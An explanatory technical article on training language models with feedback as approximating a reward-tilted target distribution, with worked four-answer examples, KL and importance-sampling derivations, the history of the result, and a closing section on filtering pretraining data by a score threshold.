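# Training language models on feedback as matching a reward-tilted distribution

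## Language models as probability distributions, and how two distributions are compared

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, they fit it to a very large body of text so that it can continue any passage plausibly. In the second, they adjust it with feedback, which can be ratings from people, scores from another model that predicts those ratings, or results from an automatic checker that runs a program or compares a numerical answer with the right one. To use this feedback, developers may discard low-scoring examples and train on the rest, or weight every example by its score. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, receives a score for it and becomes more likely to write text that scored well, usually with a penalty for becoming very different from the model at the start of this stage.

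All of these procedures push the model, at least approximately, toward the same target, which is the first-stage model's distribution over texts, multiplied by an exponentiated score and rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the penalized form of reinforcement learning to research on optimal control from the mid-2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues brought to language models in 2019. If feedback training approximates a known distribution, researchers can ask how good the approximation is and how much variety the model loses during training.

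### A probability for every text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The probabilities of all finite texts add to one only if the model reaches an end-of-text symbol with probability one. Otherwise, some probability goes to texts that never end. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) adds this symbol to the vocabulary and states the condition. The model turns its raw token scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so every token, and therefore every finite text, has a probability above zero.

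A high probability marks a text as typical of the training corpus, which is a different thing from correct. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in the first-stage objective refers to whether a statement is true. Feedback brings in a second quantity, the reward r, a function that assigns a number to every text. The first-stage model is the base model, π₀, and the model that developers adjust is the trained model, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. Since the probabilities of π_θ must still add to one, training on feedback can only move probability between texts. Whatever one text gains, others lose. (A model that answers prompts has a separate distribution for each prompt. The notation here leaves the prompt out.)

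As an example small enough to check by hand, suppose that a model can give only four answers to some prompt, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2. The base model gives the answer with the lowest reward half the time, and the answer with the highest reward only once in twenty tries on average.

### Expectation, entropy and KL divergence

The expectation of a quantity is its average over a distribution, weighting each text by its probability. The expected reward of the base model is 0.50·0 + 0.30·1 + 0.15·1 + 0.05·2 = 0.55. Under the uniform distribution u, which gives each answer probability 0.25, it is 1.0. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so researchers estimate an expectation by averaging the quantity over samples from the model.

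Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) · log π(x)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A model that always gives the same answer has entropy zero. A model that gives each of four answers with equal probability has entropy log 4, about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four answers. The base model in the example has an entropy of 1.14 nats, equivalent to an even choice among roughly three answers.

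To compare two distributions, nearly all the work on feedback training uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The logarithm measures how much more likely a text is under p than under q, and the sum averages this over texts drawn from p. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q means averaging over texts drawn from q instead, which generally changes the value. The table shows each answer's contribution to the sum in both directions between the base model and the uniform distribution.

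| Answer | Base π₀ | Reward r | Term in KL(π₀‖u) | Term in KL(u‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | +0.35 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | −0.08 | +0.40 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The divergence from base to uniform is about 0.24 nats, most of it from answer A. The divergence from uniform to base is about 0.31 nats, nearly all of it from D, which the uniform distribution produces five times as often as the base model does. The first divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the base model's entropy, 1.39 − 1.14 up to rounding. The same relation holds for any distribution over these answers, so minimizing KL to the uniform distribution is the same as maximizing entropy, as *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) notes. Replacing the uniform distribution with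 a pretrained language model changes the objective from staying as varied as possible to staying as close as possible to that model.

The direction of the KL divergence can change which of two distributions is closer to the base model π₀. Suppose the candidates are the uniform distribution and a distribution X that gives only A and B, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, the same proportions as in the base model. If the average runs over the candidate's own answers, X is closer, with KL(X‖π₀) = 0.22 against 0.31 for the uniform distribution, because X gives only answers that the base model often gives, and the average leaves out C and D. If the average runs over the base model's answers, the uniform distribution is closer, with a divergence of 0.24, while KL(π₀‖X) is infinite because the base model sometimes gives C and D and X never does.

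In feedback training, the model learns to imitate the target, p*. The forward KL, KL(p*‖π_θ), averages over the target's texts and penalizes the trained model for missing text that the target makes likely. The reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖p*), averages over the trained model's texts and penalizes it for producing text that the target makes unlikely. Infinite values also occur in practice. Dymetman considers a target that keeps only the texts a checker accepts, in their base-model proportions. The forward KL from this target to the base model is finite. The reverse KL is infinite for every ordinary language model, and so cannot rank them, because each gives rejected texts some probability, however small.

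First-stage training minimizes the forward KL, from the corpus to the model. This KL is the sum of a term that depends only on the corpus and the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the corpus texts, so fitting the model by maximum likelihood minimizes it. The model therefore learns to cover everything in the corpus, and Aboulalaâ says this causes a familiar weakness, which is that long generated texts often contain implausible tokens. If such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one.

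Textbooks often label forward KL "mass covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn against carrying these labels over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because there the penalty also helps define the target distribution. When the penalty is weak, the target may put almost all its probability on one answer, and a model that matches the target perfectly will do the same. They also show that writing the penalty as a forward KL does not make training minimize the forward KL to the target.

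### Samples from the wrong distribution

Averages under the target are hard to estimate because researchers usually cannot sample from it directly. They can sample from the base model, or from the trained model at some point in its training, and correct for the difference with importance sampling. This method estimates the average of a quantity f under p by drawing texts from q, giving each text x an importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and averaging w(x)·f(x). The estimate is exact on average, because the probability q(x) of drawing a text cancels the q(x) in its weight.

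We can estimate the expected reward under the uniform distribution by sampling from the base model. The weights for A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.83, 1.67 and 5. Twenty draws in exactly the base proportions would contain ten As, six Bs, three Cs and one D. The total weighted rewards for the four outputs are 0, 5, 5 and 10. Their sum is 20, and dividing by the twenty draws gives the correct value, 1.0.

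Often p is known only up to a constant. For example, the numerator of the reward-tilted target, π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, is easy to calculate for a given text, but Z is a sum over all texts. Self-normalized importance sampling uses the unnormalized score in place of p in the weights, then divides the weighted sum of f by the sum of the weights. Suppose each answer in the example has a score of 1, and we don't know that the scores add to 4. The weights become 2, 3.33, 6.67 and 20. Over the same twenty draws, the weighted rewards and the weights each add to 80, so the ratio is again 1.0. The method also estimates the missing constant as the average weight, 80/20 = 4.

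Self-normalizing introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows, and requires more of the sampler. According to Owen's lectures *Monte Carlo* (2018), plain importance sampling needs a sampler that can reach every outcome where both p and f are non-zero, while the self-normalized version needs one that can reach every outcome where p is non-zero, even if f is zero there. For example, a sampler that never gave answer A would not bias the plain estimate of expected reward, since A earns nothing, but the self-normalized estimate would come out at 1.33, the average over the other three answers.

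Khalifa and colleagues applied the self-normalized version to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They drew texts from it, weighted each by the target's score divided by GPT-2's probability for that text, and estimated how often texts from the target would have a given feature, such as mentioning a female character.

The method can fail when rare samples carry large weights. In the example, D has ten times the weight of A, yet 36% of batches of twenty contain no D. A batch with ten As, six Bs and four Cs gives a self-normalized estimate of 0.70, with no sign that D is missing. Owen gives a more extreme case, a simulated software project for which he wanted to estimate the probability of a very long overrun. His first sampler made every task four times as long on average, and one of its 10,000 draws received 43% of the total weight. He fixed this by lengthening only the four tasks that determined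 the finishing date.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about exp(KL(p‖q)) samples, where p is the distribution of interest and q is the sampler. With far fewer samples, the estimate will very probably be inaccurate. The result is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. Owen calculates that the theorem's guarantee at 95% confidence requires more than six trillion times that many samples. The direction of the KL matters here as well, because the average is taken over p, and the sampler must not miss texts that are likely under p. The requirement is trivial for four answers but not for long texts, because KL adds up token by token. If two models differ by an average of only 0.05 nats per token, the KL over 400 tokens is 20 nats, and exp(20) is close to 500 million.

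### What happens when reward is the only goal

The simplest use of a reward is to adjust the model until its expected reward is as high as possible. In the four-answer example, moving 0.10 of probability from A to D raises expected reward by 0.20, and moving the same amount from B or C to D raises it by 0.10. Expected reward is therefore highest when D has all the probability. At that point, expected reward has risen from 0.55 to 2, entropy has fallen from 1.14 nats to zero, and the KL from the new distribution to the base model is log 20, about 3 nats. A real language model can only approach this end point, since it never gives a text zero probability. The final distribution doesn't depend on the base probabilities, so D would still get all the probability if the base model gave that answer only once in a million tries.

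Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and describe it as a flaw in the objective. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the best action, whereas a language model is supposed to represent a varied range of texts. When several texts tie for the top reward, any distribution over them maximises the objective. Dymetman stresses that such ties are common when a checker returns only right or wrong. A model that always repeats one correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers.

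Two standard explanations for collapse are poor exploration, where the model never tries enough alternatives, and flawed rewards, which the model learns to exploit. Korbak and colleagues accept that both make collapse worse but argue that fixing them would not prevent it. Even if exploration were perfect, with training texts drawn evenly from all possible texts, the distribution with the highest expected reward would still put all its probability on the top-scoring text. And even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so that the top-scoring text was the best one, people would not want a model that could write nothing else.

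The second argument is weakest for tasks such as translation or summarization, where a user might reasonably want only the best output. Korbak and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that a full distribution can be used to measure the model's uncertainty. They add that the most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw many outputs and combine them, for instance by majority vote over the final answers, do better. These replies show that variety is useful even when only one answer is wanted, but not that all of the base model's variety is worth keeping. How much is worth keeping surely depends on the task.

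The disagreement matters in practice because it changes the purpose of the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. If that were the only reason, a better reward would need a weaker penalty and a perfect reward would need none. Korbak and colleagues argue that even a perfect reward would need the penalty.

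*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses how answer probabilities change during training. Its idealized learner has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. For the same above-average reward, a more common answer's score therefore rises faster. In the four-answer example, the initial rates are 0.135 for B and 0.073 for D, so B's lead over D grows at first even though D's reward is twice as high. B's lead over C, which has the same reward as B, also grows for as long as both remain above average.

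Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that the initial push decides which answer wins is too strong, at least for this example. The average reward passes 1 as soon as D becomes likelier than A, so B's advantage turns negative and D takes over. With sampled updates the early lead could matter more, since D may vanish from the batches before it can catch up. A real language model also shares its parameters across all its answers, so the equation is better read as describing a tendency than as a forecast.

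Korbak and colleagues list cases of this kind of collapse from 2017 to 2021 in translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and code generation, where training on reward alone made samples less fluent and more repetitive. Collapse is a concern again for models that learn to reason from automatic checkers, because some developers now drop the KL penalty, arguing that it holds back long chains of reasoning. Dymetman cites several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models trained with such checkers became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but, given many attempts, solved fewer problems than expected, and in some cases fewer than the base model.

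## The reward-tilted target: definition, derivation and temperature

A KL penalty prevents the collapse that pure reward maximization causes, because a model that always gives the top-scoring answer pays heavily for leaving the base model. The penalized objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is any distribution over texts, E_π[r] is its expected reward, and the temperature β is a positive number that sets the price of departing from the base model. Exactly one distribution makes J as large as possible. It is the reward-tilted target:

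p*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The target probability of each text x is its base probability times exp(r(x)/β), divided by the sum of these products over all texts so that the probabilities add to one. The table shows this calculation for the four-answer example at β = 1.

| Answer | Base π₀ | Reward r | exp(r) | Product | Target p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
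| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z ≈ 2.09 | 1.00 |

Answer A loses about half its probability and D's more than triples, but D is still the rarest answer because its probability started so low. The expected reward rises from 0.55 to 0.94, and the KL from the target to the base model is about 0.20 nats.

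### Why maximizing the penalized reward means approaching the target

The proof that p* maximizes J takes three lines. Start with the reverse KL from an arbitrary distribution π to the target:

KL(π‖p*) = Σ π(x) · [log π(x) − log p*(x)]

The definition of p* gives log p*(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substituting this and collecting terms,

KL(π‖p*) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging,

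E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p*)

The left side is J. On the right, β · log Z does not depend on π, so the only way to raise J is to bring π closer to p*. KL(π‖p*) reaches its minimum, zero, only when π is p*, so J has its maximum, β · log Z, there and nowhere else. Checking this on distributions from the previous section, with β = 1:

| Distribution | Expected reward | KL to base model | J | KL to target |
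|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Always D | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.73 |
| Target p* | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to log Z, about 0.74, apart from rounding. The uniform distribution's expected reward is 0.06 higher than the target's, but its KL penalty is 0.11 nats higher.

Because the identity holds for every π, it also covers models that can't match p*. In any set of models that training can reach, the one with the highest J has the smallest reverse KL to the target, as Dymetman notes in the paper on binary rewards. The identity also lets us compare two versions of a model without knowing Z, since their difference in J, divided by β, is how much closer one is to the target than the other in reverse KL. Computing the reverse KL of either version requires Z, the average of exp(r/β)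 over the base model's samples, which is hard to estimate when a few rare texts dominate it.

The identity confirms the formula without showing how anyone would find it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes a more direct route, with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimizing under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities add to one. Setting the derivative of J with respect to each π(x) to zero gives

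r(x) − β · log(π(x)/π₀(x)) = the same constant for every x

and solving for π(x) gives the tilted formula. The left side is the reward of a text minus a charge for having become more likely than it was under the base model. If this penalized reward were higher for one text than for another, moving probability toward the first would raise J. At the target, it is the same for all texts. In the example, A earns 0 plus a bonus of 0.74 for having become rarer, and D earns 2 minus a charge of 1.26, which is also 0.74.

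### The closest distribution with a given average reward

The same formula also solves a problem with no penalty. Among all distributions q whose average reward is some number m, suppose we want the one closest to the base model, measured by KL(q‖π₀). The solution is known as an information projection. Imre Csiszár studied problems of this kind in a 1975 paper on I-divergence, his name for KL.

The identity solves this problem too. Choose β so that p* has average reward m, and let q be any other distribution with the same average. Applying the identity once to q and once to p* itself, and subtracting, the reward terms cancel and so do the log Z terms:

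KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖p*) + KL(p*‖π₀)

The KL divergence from q to the base model therefore equals the KL from p* to the base model plus the KL from q to p*. Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity, since the KL values add like the squared sides of a right triangle.

For example, a model that answers like the base model 73% of the time and otherwise says D has an average reward of 0.94, the same as the target's, but its KL to the base model is 0.33 nats instead of 0.20. The difference, 0.13 nats, is its KL to the target. The mixture has a higher KL to the base model because it puts all the added probability on D, although B and C also have above-average rewards and raising their probabilities would add less KL.

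With a penalty, the developer chooses the coefficient β, which determines the average reward, whereas with a projection, the developer chooses the average reward and has to find the β that produces it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that when the number of possible texts is finite, a suitable tilt exists for every average strictly between the lowest and the highest reward. An average below the base model's requires a negative 1/β, which tilts toward lower reward. Khalifa and colleagues extend the method to several averages at once, which a later section covers.

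If the base model is uniform, staying close to it means keeping entropy high. The projection then becomes the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 and which selects the highest-entropy distribution consistent with the known averages. The target is then proportional to exp(r/β), which makes it a softmax of the rewards, the same function a language model uses to turn raw token scores into probabilities.

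Both derivations measure closeness by KL, and the exponential depends on that choice. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, note that there is often no canonical way to measure closeness, and compare KL with Wasserstein distance, which grows with how far probability has to move. Their example has a base distribution on a line with two equal clusters, centred at −2 and 2, and a reward that is highest at 2. The KL tilt reweights the existing points, cutting the left cluster's share from a half to about a tenth. The Wasserstein solution moves every point halfway toward 2, so the left cluster ends up centred at 0, where the base distribution had almost nothing. No theorem requires KL, but it is attractive for language models because it makes a text likely only if the base model gave it some probability or its reward is very high.

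### From control theory to language models

The result is older than language models. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Emanuel Todorov considered a system that moves randomly between states and a controller that can rescale the probabilities of those moves. The controller is penalized by the KL between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. Todorov showed that this penalty makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is global, and that a formula gives the best controls once the value of each state is known. According to Dymetman's paper on exponential families, Hilbert Kappen independently reached related results in 2005 for systems that change continuously.

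Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, stated the result for whole trajectories, which is the form closest to its present use. They wrote the total cost as the KL from the controlled to the uncontrolled distribution over trajectories, plus the expected cost of the states visited. The distribution that minimizes this cost is the uncontrolled distribution multiplied by the exponential of minus the state costs and divided by a constant Z that depends on the starting state. This is p* at β = 1, with text as the trajectory, the base model as the uncontrolled distribution, reward as negative cost and the prompt as the starting state. They already described the minimization as well known.

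For language models, the formula first appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained versions of GPT-2 with a KL penalty. The paper gave the optimal distribution in one line, as a benchmark for an experiment in which the reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a passage sounded, was known exactly. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their 124-million-parameter model was still well short of that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could check this only at smaller KL values, because larger ones required too many samples.

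Three years later, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) noted in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that Ziegler and colleagues had given the formula without a reference or a derivation. They supplied a derivation, proving that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to p*. They also objected that the target emerges from a reward and a coefficient β "without a clear meaning", rather than being chosen directly.

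Researchers now treat the result as a standard lemma. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) restates the identity for models that learn to reason, where each text is a complete attempt at a problem. Shin, Yun and colleagues use the same target for generators of images, language and protein structures in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026).

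### What the tilt leaves unchanged

Dividing the target probability of one text by that of another cancels Z:

p*(x)/p*(y) = π₀(x)/π₀(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

If two texts have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and they keep their base-model ratio at every β. In the example, B and C both earn 1, so B is twice as likely as C before and after the tilt. This is the precise sense in which the target preserves the base model. The rule also provides a simple test of a trained model. If B has become five times as likely as C, training has missed the target, whatever the average reward. As the previous section described, unpenalized training widens B's lead over C for a time.

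The target keeps the base model's faults as well as its variety. If the base model gives one of two equally good answers a higher probability only because it is more common on the web, the target makes it more likely by the same factor.

An experiment by Kappen and colleagues illustrates the rule for plans. Four blocks stand in a tower on a ring of four positions, and the task is to rebuild the tower on the opposite side. Without control, the system moves random blocks to neighbouring positions, with no preference for either direction. Both ways round are equally good, so the optimal control gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, whereas a planner that looked for a single best sequence would have to pick one.

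Because Z cancels, the base model and the reward are enough to compute how much more likely one text is than another under the target. Khalifa and colleagues add that even knowing Z would not provide a way to draw samples. A model that gives texts unnormalized scores like these is called an energy-based model.

Adding the same constant c to every reward does not change the target, so rewards affect it only through their differences. The constant multiplies every product and Z by exp(c/β), and this factor cancels when the products are divided by Z. For example, changing the rewards from 0, 1, 1 and 2 to −1, 0, 0 and 1 lowers Z from 2.09 to 0.77 but leaves the target the same.

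For a model that answers prompts, this holds for each prompt separately. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) fixes a prompt and gives it its own Z, because each prompt has its own set of possible answers and its own rewards. If every answer to a prompt earns 1, then at β = 1 Z is 2.72 and the target for that prompt is the base model, even though all its answers score well. Likewise, a grader who adds a point to every answer on easy prompts does not change the target. The raw weight exp(r/β) does not show how good an answer is for its prompt, because an answer with a weight of 2.72 gains probability when Z is 2 and loses it when Z is 5.

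### The role of the temperature

The table shows the target in the four-answer example as β falls.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL to base model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
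| 0.2 | <0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 2.65 | 0.26 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

When β is very large, the exponent r/β is close to zero for every answer, so the target is almost the same as the base model. As β approaches zero, the exponential for the highest-reward answer, D, outgrows all the others, and the target's probability concentrates on D. Tilting can also increase variety. In this example, entropy rises at first as β falls, because the base model's most likely answer has a low reward and the tilt moves probability from it to the other answers.

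If several texts tie for the highest reward, the ratio rule still applies, so as β approaches zero they share all the probability in the same proportions as under the base model. Without D, for example, B's probability would approach two thirds and C's one third. But setting β to exactly zero removes the penalty, so any split among the tied texts is again equally good. When the reward comes from a checker that returns only right or wrong, the limit is the base model with the wrong answers filtered out, which the next section covers.

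At the target, moving one more nat away from the base model would raise expected reward by about β units. A smaller β puts the target further from the base model, where each extra nat adds less reward. In the table, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 multiplies the KL by four but only doubles the gain in reward over the base model. Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on the Bayesian view, mention that Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 while training on human feedback, with reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. They say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain it. For weak tilts the formula does predict a square root, because the gain in reward is proportional to 1/β and the KL to 1/β². That probably explains only part of the finding, because the formula describes the targets, and a model in training need not follow them.

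The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because only r/β enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base model's answers, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.1, a summary that scores one standard deviation higher than another gets a weight about 22,000 times as large. At 0.03, the factor is about 300 trillion. With tilts this strong, the base model's probabilities have little effect on the target except among answers with nearly equal rewards.

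They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. With the same reward, every run that reached the target would have had the same KL, so at least some of these runs had probably stopped short. In some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL at a chosen value, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment.

Dymetman, in the paper on binary rewards, proposes choosing the success rate first and then solving for β. With a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). Suppose we want 90% correct answers, or odds of nine to one. A base model that is right 10% of the time needs its odds multiplied by 81, which requires β ≈ 0.23. One that is right half the time needs a factor of 9, so β ≈ 0.46. One that is already right 90% of the time needs no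 tilt, so β is infinite. Using the same β for all three models would therefore target three different success rates. Developers have to estimate how often the base model is right, which they can do by running the checker on a batch of its answers.

Some papers write β for what is 1/β here. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), for example, β = 0 gives the base model and large values give pure reward maximization. The temperature setting familiar to users of language models is also different from β here, because it sharpens or flattens the model's token probabilities without any reward. *Temper and Tilt* combines a related operation with the tilt by raising the base probabilities to a power α. The ratio rule then no longer holds. With α = 2, B would be four times as likely as C instead of twice.

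### When the target is out of reach

The formula assumes that Z is finite. This is always true if rewards have an upper limit, but it can fail if the reward grows with length. Suppose the base model ends its text with probability 1% at each token and the reward is 0.02 per token. At β = 1, each additional token multiplies the weight by 0.99 · exp(0.02), about 1.01, so the sum over ever longer texts grows without limit. The target then doesn't exist, and the penalized objective has no maximum. Capping the length makes Z finite, so the target and the maximum both exist.

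A harder problem is that p* is a distribution over whole texts, while a language model writes one token at a time. To sample from p*, a model would have to multiply the base probability of each possible next token by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations after that token, and then renormalize. Suppose that in the example A and D begin with the same word, and B and C with another. The base model starts with A and D's word 55% of the time, and the target does so only 42% of the time. That word becomes less likely, even though it can lead to the best answer, because the base model usually follows it with the worst one.

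Kappen and colleagues calculated averages of this kind by working backward from the end, which is possible when each step depends only on the current state and there are few states. Even then, the exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory to plan how to stack four blocks on six positions over eleven steps. In a language model, the state is all the text so far, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with length, so a trained network has to estimate the averages from that text.

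Some networks cannot represent the target distribution. Dymetman gives a small example with a vocabulary of three tokens and texts three tokens long, where a checker accepts a text if its last token matches its first. The trained model predicts each token from only the one before it. Even with a moderate β, the target makes the third token depend on the first, so no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce it. Real networks use all the preceding text, but Dymetman cites proofs that for some ordinary token-by-token models and simple checkers, no model of the same kind can match the filtered distribution. Researchers suspect that even requiring a particular word can be enough to cause this. The identity still holds in these cases, but training moves toward the closest model available, which may be a poor approximation of p*.

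Moitra and colleagues found a related obstacle for diffusion models, which generate images and other continuous data by removing noise step by step. For a reward that only penalizes the square of one coordinate, no efficient algorithm can sample from the tilted distribution in general, even approximately, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for all NP-hard problems, which most computer scientists doubt. The same reward is easy to handle with a Wasserstein penalty. The proof does not automatically apply to text.

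## Filtering by a score threshold as conditioning

The simplest way to train on scores is to discard every text that scores below a threshold t and train on the rest. Most leading developers filter their pretraining corpus in some form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that remove sexual content and unneeded personal data.

Let π₀ stand here for the distribution of texts in the corpus, which a base model trained on all of it would approximate. The texts that survive the filter follow the distribution

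p_t(x) = π₀(x)/Z if r(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the fraction of the corpus that survives. By the ordinary definition of conditional probability, p_t is the corpus distribution given that the score is at least t. It is also a reward-tilted target, for a new reward that is 0 when a text passes and minus infinity when it fails. The exponentials of these rewards are 1 and 0 at every temperature, so β has no effect. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, write this target as the base probability times an indicator, which equals 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other.

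For every text that passes the filter, p_t(x)/π₀(x) is 1/Z, so the KL from the filtered distribution to the original is −log Z. Filtering the four-answer example at t = 1 removes A and keeps half the probability, so the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The table compares the filtered distribution with the exponential tilt that has the same average reward.

| | Base π₀ | Filter at t = 1 | Exponential tilt, β ≈ 0.72 |
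|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| C (reward 1) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| D (reward 2) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Expected reward | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| KL to base | 0 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Entropy | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.33 |

The filter has to move further from the original distribution to reach the same average reward, because it ignores how far a text is above the threshold. B is six times as likely as D both before and after filtering, although D's reward is twice as high. The exponential tilt gives D much more probability, but 16% of the answers it produces are still A.

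### The price of a guarantee

If the aim is that every text passes, no distribution is closer to the original than the filtered one. Let q be any distribution that gives only passing texts. On those texts π₀(x) equals Z · p_t(x), so

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖p_t) − log Z

The first term on the right is zero only when q is p_t. A model that always answers D also satisfies the guarantee, but its KL to the unfiltered distribution is 3.00 nats, of which 2.30 are its KL to the filtered distribution.

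Allowing a small share of texts to fail keeps the distribution much closer to the original. With a pass-or-fail reward, the β ≈ 0.46 from the previous section raises the share of passing texts from half to 90%, at a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the original. Removing the remaining 10% that fail adds another 0.33 nats.

Filters on real corpora usually remove far less than half of the documents. Removing 5% gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of about 0.05 nats per document, and removing 10% gives about 0.11. By this measure the filtered corpus is almost the same as the original, which is true for most of the text, but the measure gives little information about the documents removed.

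### When the score is wrong

The filter conditions on the score, which may differ from the quality that developers care about. Suppose each answer in the example stands for a large class of texts, and a classifier misjudges a tenth of each class. The filter then keeps a tenth of A and nine tenths of the rest, so half the corpus still survives and the KL divergence from the original corpus is still 0.69 nats. But one in ten surviving texts is now an A, so the filter no longer guarantees that A is excluded.

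Developers can miss fewer unwanted documents by rejecting more text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their simplest filter rejected any document with two or more terms from a list of 6,178. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Passing the flagged documents to a classifier with a demanding threshold reduced this to 0.94%. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is about 0.09 nats per document in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

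The strictest filter lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed biology from 43% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of chance. The average over four general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. A version that used the classifier for the final part of training scored 57.9%, higher than the unfiltered model. I would not read that as a benefit of filtering, because the filtered models also received replacement documents, and differences this small may be due to chance.

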